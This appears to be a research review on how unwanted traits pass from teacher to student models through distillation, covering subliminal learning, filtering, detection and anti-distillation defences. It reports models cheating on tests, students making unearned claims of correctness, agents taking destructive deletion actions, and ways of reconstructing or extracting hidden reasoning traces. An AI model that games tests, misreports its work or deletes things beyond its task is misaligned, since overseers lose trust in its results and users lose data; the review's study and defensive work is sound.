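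After training, the model cheated more than before, probably because of the reasoning that led to the honest solutions. Half of the traces mentioned the tests, and 32% included a stated intention to pass them. One trace pointed out that a test expected the wrong minimum of three numbers and discussed writing code to get around this, but the final function was correct. The filter checked only the function, so it kept the trace.

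Among other OpenAI models trained on the same data, GPT-4o cheated more, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often, cheated less. But in every model, this training led to more cheating than training that kept the instruction in the prompt. Hidden signals between copies of the same model can't fully explain these results.

Azarbal and colleagues did not train a model on the answers alone, which would have shown whether the traces caused the increase. They also created the mismatch deliberately, by encouraging cheating and then hiding the encouragement, and they don't think this explains cheating by leading models. Still, the experiment shows that a filter can classify every answer correctly and leave data that makes a student model worse.

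A better filter would have to examine how the model reached its answer. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) does this with gradients, the changes to a model's weights that a training example would produce. Of the examples its method kept, 88% passed tests for genuine solutions, compared with 71% for an earlier method that cuts off the reasoning at different points. The other 12% is still much larger than the 1.2% that was enough in Khalifa and colleagues' experiment, though the tasks differ.

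### When to replace and when to delete

Deleting bad examples is reasonable when a developer can identify them precisely and they are the main cause of the behaviour. As a check, the researchers who worked with Olmo 3 built an artificial mixture of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 ordinary conversations. A language model acting as judge found 97% of the bad examples, and deleting what it flagged reduced harmful responses from 18.7% to zero. But the same judge failed on most of Olmo's broader habits.

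The DeepMind results and the replication favour replacement for habits that leak in from the rest of the data. Replacement also keeps the prompts, so the student still gets practice at role-play or questions about dates. But the developer first has to find out which prompts matter, which can be hard to guess. DeepMind's team found the link between role-play and blackmail by training models on many different mixtures.

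Replacement also requires a second teacher without the unwanted trait, and the student may pick up that teacher's habits. In DeepMind's experiments, training on responses to fewer than 100 prompts could increase blackmail, so a developer would have to test the student for new traits as well as the old one.

Replacing responses may work only on the subjects that the new examples cover. The 660 honest answers about China nearly eliminated the Llama student's false denials on that subject, but Qwen's other 20,000 responses stayed in the training data. Whatever in them had caused the denials could still affect the student on untested subjects.

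When the data can't be cleaned, the developer can change the training. Khalifa and colleagues penalised cheating during reinforcement learning. The penalty requires only a program that detects changes to the files. A larger penalty reduced Qwen2.5-7B's cheating on HumanEval from 38% to 15%, although it applied only to the number game.

Another option is on-policy distillation. *OPD Before RL* (2026) compared it with ordinary fine-tuning on answers to science questions that a teacher had written to satisfy a list of grading criteria. After reinforcement learning, 75.2% of the fine-tuned student's responses contained claims about meeting the criteria or being correct, compared with 1.7% for the student trained with on-policy distillation. When the grader ignored these claims in the flagged responses, the fine-tuned student's score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, while the other student's score fell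 only from 0.894 to 0.889.

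## Can traces carry traits that no reader can see?

A reasoning trace can carry a trait that no reader would find in it, at least when the teacher and student models start from the same base model. But most of the evidence comes from lists of numbers rather than reasoning traces, and small changes to the training can make the effect disappear.

### The standard experiment

Cloud, Le and colleagues reported the effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. A student acquires a teacher's trait from outputs whose meaning has nothing to do with that trait. This differs from the visible habits that survive filtering, where mild examples may remain in the data. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, describe the usual procedure:

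1. Researchers give a model a trait, usually through a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) such as "You love cats." This model is the teacher.
2. They ask the teacher for something unrelated, such as more numbers to continue the list 378, 232, 489, 550.
3. They delete every response that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on 10,000 of the remaining examples, without the system prompt about cats. This copy is the student.
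5. They ask the student 50 variations of "What is your favourite animal?" and count how often it names the cat.

A control student trains on numbers the model wrote without the cat prompt. If only the first student comes to prefer cats, training on number lists in general can't be the cause.

The effect can be large, but it varies by trait. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues found that the open model Qwen2.5-7B named the wolf in 8.9% of its answers before training, and in up to 50.4% after training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves. They found no effect for dolphins. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) also finds that the strength of transfer varies a lot between traits.

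Traits other than animal preferences transfer too. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* tested a preference for one answer letter in multiple-choice questions. The preference transferred in seven of eight models, but the shift was small, ranging from under 0.2 to about 10 percentage points.

### Reasoning traces and ordinary answers

Cloud and colleagues also used step-by-step solutions to GSM8K word problems to transfer misalignment, a general tendency towards harmful behaviour. In *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with animal preferences. Their teacher, a Qwen2.5-7B model with a system prompt telling it to love a particular animal, wrote reasoning for GSM8K problems and everyday questions from CommonsenseQA. They then used fixed rules and a second model, GPT-4.1, to remove every response that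 referred to the animal.

Students trained on this reasoning rarely named the animal when the researchers asked the usual short questions, but they named it more often when the questions ended with a prompt to reason step by step. The traces had carried the trait, but it showed mainly in conditions that resembled the training. A developer who tests a student only with short, direct questions could miss a trait that came from reasoning traces.

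Transfer through reasoning also depended on the subject and was stronger on average for the everyday questions than for mathematics. By comparison, lists of people's names strongly transferred preferences for all nine animals. Summaries of news stories gave mixed results. A preference for whales transferred almost completely, but one for giraffes did not transfer at all.

The teacher in these tests was a general-purpose model, so its solutions were presumably far shorter than a reasoning model's traces. A longer trace has more tokens that could carry a signal, but also more ordinary content for the student to learn. These results don't show which matters more.

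Abilities can transfer too, not just preferences. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a larger Qwen model to count letters, then had it answer 11,000 everyday instructions, with anything about counting or spelling removed. Training a student on those answers raised its letter-counting score from 27.3% to 44.1%. The score reached 59.8% when the researchers restricted all the training to the attention layers, which pass information between tokens. A control student, trained on the original model's answers, scored 26.6%.

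In another experiment, the teacher cheated at a chess benchmark that a model can win only by cheating. Students trained on its number lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Students of teachers without this tendency tried to cheat in at most 7.3% of games.

For each token, Dubiński and colleagues trained the chess students on the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely choices, not only on the text. In another test, the teacher answered in French if a question contained a female name. Students trained with probabilities needed 90,000 number lists to do the same for 23.5% of such questions, and they answered none of the other questions in French. A student that saw only the text needed 4.5 million lists and reached 17.0% at best. Anyone who trains on another company's published traces has only the text.

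### Why imitation pulls a student towards its teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved that one small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. The argument takes a few lines. Let $\theta_0$ be the weights that both models start from, and let $\theta_0+\delta$ be the teacher's weights after a small change that gave it the trait. For some text $x$, let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its weights. To first order, the teacher's outputs on $x$ differ from the student's by $J\delta$. A gradient step that shrinks the squared difference changes the student's weights by

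$$\Delta\theta=\eta\,J^{\top}J\,\delta$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, a small positive number. The part of this change that points towards the teacher is

$$\delta^{\top}\Delta\theta=\eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^2\ge 0$$

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the text is about. If the teacher learned to prefer owls through a small gradient step, the student's step on a list of numbers also slightly increases its preference for owls. The square appears only because both models respond to weight changes through the same $J$. A student with different starting weights has a different $J$, and its step could go in any direction.

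This argument covers one small step, while real fine-tuning takes hundreds, and it doesn't determine how much of the trait will transfer. It also can't explain transfer in the standard experiment, where the teacher gets its trait from a system prompt, so its weights are identical to the student's and $\delta$ is zero.

### A direction in the activations

Blank and colleagues propose that the student learns a steering vector. For each token in a text, a model computes a list of numbers called activations. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to the activations to shift the model's behaviour, for example towards talking about cats.

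They measured how the cat prompt shifts the teacher's activations, and how training shifts the student's. With $h$ for the original model's activations and an average over many number prompts $x$, the two vectors are

$$v_{\text{teacher}}=\mathbb{E}_x\big[h(\text{cat prompt},x)-h(\text{neutral prompt},x)\big]$$

$$v_{\text{student}}=\mathbb{E}_x\big[h_{\text{student}}(\text{neutral prompt},x)-h(\text{neutral prompt},x)\big]$$

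The two vectors became closely aligned during training, while in control students the similarity stayed at about 0.1. To test whether the vectors cause the effect, Blank and colleagues removed $v_{\text{teacher}}$ from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers. Students trained on those numbers acquired almost none of the preference, even though the teacher still had the cat prompt. Adding the vector to a model without the prompt produced numbers that did pass on the preference. In the trained student, undoing the shift along $v_{\text{student}}$ removed more than half of the preference, so the vector explains much, but not all, of the effect.

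This account explains how a student model can pick up a love of cats from numbers. Adding the vector makes a model talk about cats, and it also slightly changes which numbers the model writes, because of quirks in that model's weights. The filter removes the talk about cats but leaves the numbers. The easiest way for the student to imitate those numbers is to learn the vector, which makes the student talk about cats too.

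It also predicts which traits will transfer. Across 16 animals, the better a vector worked when the researchers added it directly, the more of the preference the student acquired (correlation 0.75). For four animals, including frogs and giraffes, the vector did not work and the student did not acquire the preference. Prediction is still far from dependable, and *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* describes the effect as so brittle that changing any one of many variables can remove it.

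Each example adds very little. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, scored each response by how much more likely the trait prompt made it. With $r$ for the response and $x$ for the question, the score is

$$G=\log P(r\mid\text{trait prompt},x)-\log P(r\mid\text{neutral prompt},x)$$

where they averaged the second term over several neutral prompts. An example's score said little about how far one training step on it moved the student towards the trait (correlations of 0.05 to 0.27). When they grouped examples by score and trained a separate student on each group for 200 steps, the correlation rose to between 0.77 and 0.85. An inspector who checks examples one at a time is therefore looking for something that is barely there in any of them.

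Within a response, a few tokens seem to matter most. Schrodi and colleagues call them divergence tokens, which occur at the rare positions where teachers with different traits would write different tokens. After "412, 533," for example, an owl-loving teacher's most likely next token might be 6, while a cat-loving teacher's might be 7. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), leaving these tokens out of the loss removes most of the transfer. Schrodi and colleagues also ruled out an earlier explanation, that certain numbers are linked with certain animals in the model's vocabulary, by showing that the effect persisted without those numbers.

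### Where the steering account falls short

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) supports one part of this account and disputes another. Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy copy as both teacher and student. The noise made the change in preference 1.9 times as large in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as large in a Llama model. It should have weakened the signal if the numbers reflected real associations, such as cats having nine lives. This suggests the signal depends on accidental features of the weights that teacher and student share.

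But Hadley and Gultepe found a matching vector only in students whose teacher had itself been steered with one, although students of prompted teachers acquired the preference at least as well. The way they measured the match may explain part of the disagreement, because they compared students with a vector derived from requests to describe the animal, not from the system prompt. That can't be the whole explanation, since they also failed to train a steering vector on a prompted teacher's numbers.

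Dubiński and colleagues found that a single vector can't reproduce everything a student learns. They taught a teacher an arbitrary rule, the output of a small random neural network that turns four whole numbers into four others. A student that trained on the teacher's probabilities for unrelated words explained 38% of the variation in the correct outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher. A steering vector trained directly on the task did equally well, at 39%. When the inputs fell halfway between whole numbers, however, the vector explained only 11% and the student still explained 29%. (From the teacher's text alone, the student learned to answer with four numbers, but nothing about the rule.)

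The signal may also be simpler in some models than in others. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, counted how often a biased teacher wrote each number first and drew new numbers at random with those frequencies. This removed the numbers' order and their connection to the question, yet the new lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in small Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo models. Earlier studies found that shuffling a teacher's numbers across its responses sharply reduced the effect in GPT-4.1 nano, Qwen and Gemma. For some models, then, a simple count would show that the numbers are unusual, but not that they are connected to owls.

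### Is it an artifact of low-rank fine-tuning?

Most of these experiments use LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning. LoRA freezes each weight matrix $W_0$ and trains only a small addition:

$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the size of the addition, and the rank $r$, the shared dimension of the thin matrices $B$ and $A$, limits how complicated the addition can be. Nief and colleagues call subliminal learning an artifact of this method. In their tests, the effect was weak at very low ranks, peaked at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles, and fell again at high ranks. It disappeared with full fine-tuning, which trains every weight. Blank and colleagues also found no effect with full fine-tuning in three models.

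Later results contradict the strong form of this claim. Tang and colleagues observed transfer in a Pythia model under full fine-tuning. When other researchers repeated the cat experiment with Qwen2.5-7B and tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, transfer was no longer weak at low ranks. High ranks and full fine-tuning needed more data. With 250,000 examples, preferences for owls and dogs transferred at every LoRA rank, and transfer under full fine-tuning approached the same strength as the number of examples grew towards a million. Training on the original 10,000 examples up to 40 times helped less than training on 25,800 distinct examples twice, perhaps because only new examples contain new divergence tokens.

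Low rank therefore seems to make the effect easier to produce, but doesn't seem to cause it. This fits the steering account, because a low-rank addition can do little more than push activations in a few directions. Nief and colleagues found that at ranks below 64, a single direction in the trained weights was enough to produce most of the effect. Developers who train on hundreds of thousands of traces may have enough data to produce the effect under full fine-tuning, though their data would also be far more varied than lists of numbers.

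Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depends on the context, and this finding has held up better. The wolf student, trained under Qwen's default system prompt, showed the preference 50.4% of the time with that prompt, 12.9% with no system prompt, and 19.9% with a prompt that called it ChatGPT. Another student, trained under the ChatGPT prompt, named the wolf 97.9% of the time with that prompt and 0.9% with Qwen's default. A student can thus seem free of a trait under one system prompt and show it almost every time under another.

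### Does the student need the teacher's base model?

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Dubiński and colleagues found that the letter-counting ability did not transfer from Qwen to Nvidia's Nemotron either. The Nemotron student scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control, although it reached 80.9% when the researchers trained it on counting directly. Blank and colleagues offer a reason: a steering vector from one model usually helped predict that model's own biased numbers, but a vector from OLMo made predictions of Qwen's numbers worse.

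Tang and colleagues tested the condition more thoroughly. They trained thousands of students on number lists while varying what teacher and student had in common. They counted the students that gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did. The last column gives the median gain among those students only, in percentage points.

| Teacher and student | Above every control | Median gain |
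|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in another order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

In every row, more students beat all their controls than would be expected by chance, so a shared base model isn't necessary, though it makes a very large difference. A gain of one or two points would be easy to miss in a study with only a few students, which may be why other studies found no effect. The Pythia models are tiny by current standards, at 160 million parameters, and the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after training so long that it damaged their general language ability.

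The condition matters less in on-policy distillation, where the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for the student's own text. In that setting, a preference for bears transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Tang and colleagues removed text that mentioned bears, but the teacher's probabilities still favoured words related to them, so the student could learn the preference directly from those probabilities. When the researchers left animal names out of the loss, almost none of the preference transferred from a small Pythia model to a larger one. A filter that checks only the text would have missed this route. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, in some settings, a judge's hidden trait reached a student through just the scores it gave the student's answers.

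Transfer between model families is easier through ordinary prose. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* describes passing on positive feelings about Catholicism, the United Kingdom, New York City, Stalin and Ronald Reagan through normal-looking text. The text probably carries faint associations with the subject rather than a hidden signal in the strict sense. Answers to open questions leave room for such associations, and a filter for obvious references will miss them. Students trained on such text from a Stalin-loving teacher sometimes came to love Lenin instead, as one would expect if they had learned from associations.

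A hidden signal that depends on arbitrary details of a model's weights should fade between unrelated models, while an association that any reader could in principle learn should work about equally well in all of them. If a trait passes easily from one family to another, as blackmail passed from Gemma to Nemotron, the first explanation to consider is that the filter missed some content. A developer can remove most of the hidden signal, in theory, by choosing a teacher from another family, but this won't stop the associations from carrying over.

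### Agents' records of their actions

Developers also train agents on records of what other agents did. Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, tested whether such records can pass on a habit of deleting things. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 150 tasks where deletion was the right response, and had it write 400 plans for 60 harmless tasks, such as reading files and producing reports. They discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or used a word such as "remove", "wipe" or "clean". They then trained a fresh copy of Llama on the remaining plans.

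The student then faced 100 tasks where deletion was possible but not required, such as dealing with a suspicious file. Its first action was destructive in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model. A student whose teacher had trained on random harmless tasks also began with a destructive action in 16.4% of trials, so much of this gap did not come from the teacher's habit. Both students had learned to act immediately instead of investigating first.

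In a second test, the agents had up to eight turns to investigate and act, and their actions were carried out. The table shows the percentage of episodes. The control's teacher trained on the original 150 tasks, but with a reversible action in place of each deletion.

| Model | Destructive action first | Ended with something destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| Control student | 4.9 | 11.2 |
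| Student of the deleting teacher | 24.9 | 33.9 |

This is good evidence that the habit itself transferred, although its strength ranged from 8.8% to 59.8% across training runs in the first test. A version of the habit that appeared only after a trigger phrase did not transfer.

It is less clear that the signal was hidden. The filter discarded between 39% and 84% of the deleting teacher's plans but almost none of the control teachers'. It removed every plan for some tasks, so the mix of remaining tasks may itself have given the student a signal. Dang and colleagues point out that an auditor could approve each remaining plan and still miss a pattern in the whole collection. Results from larger Qwen models weaken this explanation, because the filter kept most of their data and the habit still transferred.

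An auditing model did no better than the word filter. It judged 1,200 plans that had passed the filter and removed one. Students trained on the rest chose destruction first in 41.8% of trials. A Qwen student of the Llama teacher, which is from a different model family, did so in 25.5% of trials, up from 16.2% before training. There was no matching control for Qwen, so the general tendency to act at once could explain all of this small rise.

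### Paraphrasing the data

If the signal lies in the exact choice of tokens, rewriting the text should destroy it. Hadley and Gultepe cite earlier findings that paraphrasing the text or shuffling the numbers does destroy it. But Liu and colleagues cite another study in which transfer between copies of the same model survived rewriting.

The outcome may depend on which model does the rewriting. Blank and colleagues found subliminal learning from data in which the biased teacher only paraphrased existing text, so a teacher that rewrites a trace can evidently add its own signal. A developer who relies on paraphrasing should therefore use a model from another family that has no unwanted habits. Even then, the rewritten text will keep any associations in its content. A direct test on long reasoning traces would be valuable because rewriting them could also damage the steps that make them worth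 learning from.

### Finding the trait

Someone could also deliberately plant a hidden trait in traces, so developers have reason to check outside data even when they trust their own models.

In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) look for the instruction behind the data. Fine-tuning loss is lowest when the model's distribution matches the teacher's, so they search for the system prompt that makes the data most likely, without changing the weights. In theory, that is the teacher's own prompt. Their method, SALVE, first finds the best prompt as a block of raw numbers, then prompts the model to put it into words, and keeps the sentences that best predict the data.

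SALVE named the teacher's favourite animal in 18 of 20 runs. For a cat-loving teacher, it recovered a prompt describing an assistant with "a profound love for cats". The best existing method succeeded in 7 runs, and seven other methods succeeded in none. SALVE could also find the trait in data that had no effect on a student, and in some of those cases the trait did transfer once Hu and colleagues changed how the student trained. Data can therefore carry a trait even when a student trained on it doesn't show it. However, SALVE is limited to traits that a prompt can express, and none of the system prompts that Dubiński and colleagues tried reproduced the letter-counting ability.

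A developer who already knows the trait can limit it during training. Liu and colleagues tracked how far the student had moved towards the trait and added a penalty when it went too far. This lowered the share of malicious answers from 29.55% to 6.45% with little loss of accuracy on the main task.

Egan and colleagues' method, published in October 2026, doesn't require knowing the trait in advance. It assumes that a teacher's trait affects everything the teacher writes in much the same way, while each task exercises different skills. They have one teacher write several datasets and fine-tune the same base model on each separately. If $\Delta_j$ is the change in the weights from dataset $j$, $\bar\Delta$ is the average change and $S$ measures how the changes vary around that average, their estimate of the trait's direction is

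$$\hat u=\frac{S^{-1}\bar\Delta}{\lVert S^{-1}\bar\Delta\rVert}$$

This amounts to dividing each direction's average by its variance. Suppose a skill changes the weights by 5 on average with a variance of 25, and the trait changes them by 1 with a variance of 0.01. The skill then gets a coefficient of 0.2 and the trait a coefficient of 100.

Egan and colleagues tested this with ten kinds of data for each animal, including both sets of reasoning traces. They estimated the direction from nine datasets and removed it from the model trained on the tenth. At a suitable strength, this eliminated the preference with almost no effect on task performance. When they pushed the model roughly five to eight times as far along the direction, it began mentioning the animal in answers to unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France. A developer can therefore learn what the trait is without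 a test designed for it.

The method returns a direction even when there is no trait, so a person still has to interpret the result. Egan and colleagues tried it on only one model, with low-rank training and the same trait prompt behind every dataset. The method also assumes that the trait affects all the data equally. That assumption would fail for a trait that appears only under certain conditions, such as answering in French after a female name, and they have not tested that case. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* takes a related approach that doesn't need the training data. It identifies the trait by comparing the change in the student's weights with directions that represent particular words in the base model.

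## Can developers stop others from learning from their models' traces?

Developers can make a model's traces much harder to obtain, but they probably can't stop others from learning from the model while its answers and summaries remain available. They can also change the traces so that other models learn less from them, but one well-known method failed once the student models were trained further, unless it also ruined the teacher model. Hiding traces also deprives customers and outside evaluators of evidence of what the model is doing.

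### Why companies hide traces

Traces are worth copying because they show how a model reaches its answer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes them as a prime target for this reason in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). It also warns that a copy can gain a model's abilities without its safety measures. A model that refuses to help with cyberattacks could still pass on the skills for them, through its traces, to a model that doesn't refuse.

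OpenAI, Anthropic and Google therefore hide the full trace and show customers a summary. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, the median summary is about 592 tokens, roughly a quarter of the length of the trace.

Hiding the trace is a problem when a task takes several requests, because the model needs its earlier reasoning to continue. The companies return the traces to the customer as encrypted text instead of storing them. The customer's software can't read this text but sends it back with the next request.

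### The accusations

In February 2026, Anthropic accused several competitors of collecting its models' output on a large scale and training on it, as Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) recount in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*. It described campaigns that used many accounts in different locations. In some reported cases, a rival used a closed model to score its own model's answers during reinforcement learning, which doesn't require copying any traces. The same month, OpenAI told Congress that DeepSeek was trying to distil American models.

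DeepSeek had faced similar accusations when it released R1 in early 2025. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) write that these were later rebutted but returned in 2026. For the rebuttal, they cite DeepSeek's own paper in *Nature*, among other sources.

OpenAI made a more specific accusation in September. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026), OpenAI first noticed attempts to extract hidden reasoning on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July it counted 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it stopped the campaign. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of this activity to people working for Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models. It published no technical evidence for this and told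 CyberScoop it was withholding further details for security reasons. CyberScoop asked Moonshot for comment but printed no reply.

The US government has largely sided with the American companies. In September 2026, three agencies issued an advisory accusing Chinese companies of distillation on an industrial scale. In April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved a bill to identify and punish such campaigns, according to the think tank CNAS (2026).

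Outsiders can't easily check any of these accusations, because the evidence consists mostly of the accusers' usage logs. A suspicious pattern of requests also doesn't show what the requester did with the answers. The accusers object only to distillation without permission, since distillation itself is widely practised in their own industry. OpenAI's revised usage policies, in force since 20 November, forbid customers to use its models' output to build a competing model, including by using the models to grade answers or select training data.

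### Traces that teach less

A company that shows its traces can try to make them less useful for training, or mark them so that it can later recognise a model trained on them. Both defences try to put a property into the text that a reader shouldn't notice but a student model should pick up. In subliminal learning, this happens by accident.

Antidistillation sampling, which Savani and colleagues introduced in 2025, changes how the teacher picks each token. The developer can't know who will train on the traces, so it uses a small model of its own as a stand-in for the student. Let $\phi$ be the stand-in's weights, $p_\phi$ its token probabilities, $c$ the text so far and $\ell(\phi)$ its loss on the task the developer wants to protect. A small training step on token $t$ moves the weights in the direction $\nabla\log p_\phi(t\mid c)$. To first order, the effect of that step on the loss is proportional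 to

$$h(t)=\nabla\ell(\phi)\cdot\nabla\log p_\phi(t\mid c)$$

If $h(t)$ is positive, learning the token makes the student worse at the task. With $q$ for the teacher's own probabilities, the teacher then picks tokens with probability

$$\tilde q(t\mid c)\propto q(t\mid c)\,e^{\lambda h(t)}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence. Suppose the teacher gives one token a probability of 60% and another 40%, and that $h$ is 0 for the first and 1 for the second. With $\lambda=1$, the second token's weight rises from 0.4 to about 1.09, and the teacher picks it 64% of the time. The teacher now usually writes the token it considered worse, which is why the method also harms the teacher.

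Javaheri and colleagues tested whether the damage to the student lasts. They trained a small Qwen model on traces from a larger one at three strengths of the defence, which reduced the teacher's own performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. All three made the student worse at first. The researchers then trained every student further with reinforcement learning, as a company copying a rival's model presumably would. At the two lower strengths, the students ended up almost as good as one trained on unaltered traces, and better than a model that had reinforcement learning without any traces. The damage lasted only at the highest strength, where the teacher's traces had become so bad that nobody would pay for them.

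Even a 10% loss would probably be too much for a commercial model, and a competitor could undo the defence. However, Javaheri and colleagues tested it on only one student model, with 500 million parameters, and only in mathematics.

Trace rewriting seems to avoid making the teacher worse at solving problems. The teacher solves the problem normally, and a second model rewrites the trace before anyone else sees it. An earlier version of this idea removed the teacher's comments to itself and put each intermediate result before the reasoning that led to it. For 17 × 24, the trace might give 408 before 340 and 68, the two numbers that add up to it. A person could follow this easily, but a student model would learn to write the sum before the numbers being added.

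That version had only a limited effect on students. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, got a much stronger effect by simply instructing the second model to make the trace less useful for training while preserving its meaning. They then used another model to propose better instructions, and scored each proposal by how far it lowered the accuracy of several stand-in students. The best instructions reduced students' accuracy by up to 61.3%, and the rewritten answers were at least as accurate as the originals. Stronger students lost more accuracy, perhaps because they learned the faulty reasoning more thoroughly.

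It is unclear how well these defences would hold up against a determined opponent. Javaheri and colleagues know of no earlier study that tested a distillation defence after further reinforcement learning. Students can also adapt by concentrating on the teacher's most useful outputs, and *The Distillation Game* finds a large difference between students that do this and students that treat all outputs alike. It also proposes a defence that requires less computation, which combines the teacher's probabilities with those of a stand-in student and needs no gradients.

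*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) argues that defences against distillation can't yet be compared properly because researchers make different assumptions about what the attacker can do. This matters outside research too, since a company might cite such a defence to show that it complied with a regulation.

### Watermarks that a student inherits

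A watermark can provide evidence of copying, though it doesn't prevent it. In Ma and colleagues' version, the rewriting model inserts an arbitrary association into the traces, in the form "trigger = target". If the traces pair "marlin" with "teapot", for example, and a competitor's model later answers "marlin" with "teapot", that model probably learned from those traces.

Let $V$ be 1 if the test finds the watermark and 0 if it doesn't. For a small error rate $\varepsilon$, a good watermark needs

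$$\Pr[V(\text{student of marked traces})=1]\ge 1-\varepsilon,\qquad \Pr[V(\text{any other model})=1]\le\varepsilon$$

Many earlier watermarks did not meet the second condition. They relied on slight shifts in how often certain tokens appear, which can also occur by chance, so an accused company could plausibly deny copying. An arbitrary pairing is much harder to attribute to chance. If an unrelated model would produce the target once in a thousand tries, the chance that it does so three times in a row is about one in a billion. Ma and colleagues report almost no false alarms using only a few test questions.

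Such a watermark could help with accusations like OpenAI's against Moonshot, where the public has to rely on the accuser's word. But a positive test shows only that the student was trained on marked text. Because customers post AI output online, a company that trains on web pages could pick up the watermark without querying the model. A developer trying to avoid detection could also rewrite the text before training on it. Zhang and colleagues consider it an open question whether watermarks would survive rewriting.

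Any student model could learn the pairing of "marlin" with "teapot" because it is ordinary content, unlike the signals that depend on a shared base model. That makes the watermark useful against unrelated models, but someone could also find and remove it.

### How well hiding works

Hiding the trace prevents direct copying, but the answer and the summary still contain much of the same information. Zhang and colleagues showed in March 2026 that a separate model can use the answer and summary to write a plausible new trace. The new trace doesn't have to match the hidden one, as long as a student model can learn from it.

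The researchers tested this on GPT-5.4 mini with two student models, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. Each training set covered about 10,000 questions. The table shows percentage accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, and on JEEBench, which also includes physics and chemistry.

| Training data | Qwen, MATH500 | Llama, MATH500 | Qwen, JEEBench | Llama, JEEBench |
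|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 42.1 | 28.3 | 16.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4 | 13.0 | 27.6 | 6.3 |
| Its summaries and answers | 19.8 | 16.4 | 1.6 | 5.5 |
| Reconstructed traces | 76.0 | 52.4 | 43.7 | 19.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1's own traces | 72.2 | 59.6 | 43.7 | 23.8 |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise the Llama student's rise from 16.4% to 52.4%. But the student scored 42.1% before any training, so most of that rise only returned it to its original score. Learning directly from summaries made both students far worse, and in that limited sense the summaries did protect the model.

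The reconstructed traces were also mostly no better than those from R1, which anyone can download. This isn't surprising, because R1 is about as good as GPT-5.4 mini on these tests. Reconstruction should matter more when the hidden model is much better than any open one, and one result gives some support for this. When the reconstructing model had learned only from a weak reasoning model's traces, the Qwen student scored 31.6% on JEEBench with reconstructed traces and 19.7% with the weak model's own.

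In other tests, Zhang and colleagues used R1 as the target and treated its traces as hidden. With the weaker reconstruction, the Qwen student scored 36.3% on JEEBench, compared with 43.7% when it learned from the real traces. The untrained model scored 28.3%, so hiding the traces removed less than half of the possible gain. Withholding the summaries as well gave much more protection, lowering the student's score to 29.7%, barely above the untrained model's.

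Further reinforcement learning seems to make up for what reconstructed traces lack. Javaheri and colleagues tested reconstructed traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. For the first two, they could compare students trained on the reconstructed traces with students trained on the full hidden ones. After reinforcement learning, the two groups performed about equally well in mathematics. The students had at most 3 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the models a serious competitor would train.

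In August 2026, researchers disclosed that encrypted reasoning blocks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also worked outside the conversation, account and model they came from, which made it possible to recover the text inside. Schneier (2026) quotes their findings in *Stealing AI Reasoning Traces*. The researchers decoded 315,320 blocks that customers had posted publicly, mostly without knowing what was in them, and found 367 pieces of personal data and 182 credentials. The July campaign against OpenAI exploited a similar weakness. OpenAI stresses in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* that nobody broke the encryption itself. The company has since fixed the flaw.

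### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI described its newer defences on 20 November 2026 in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. The company trains its models to refuse requests for their reasoning, and uses other models to check requests and output for leaks. An encrypted block now works only with the conversation that produced it. A separate team looks for groups of accounts that act together, and closes thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week.

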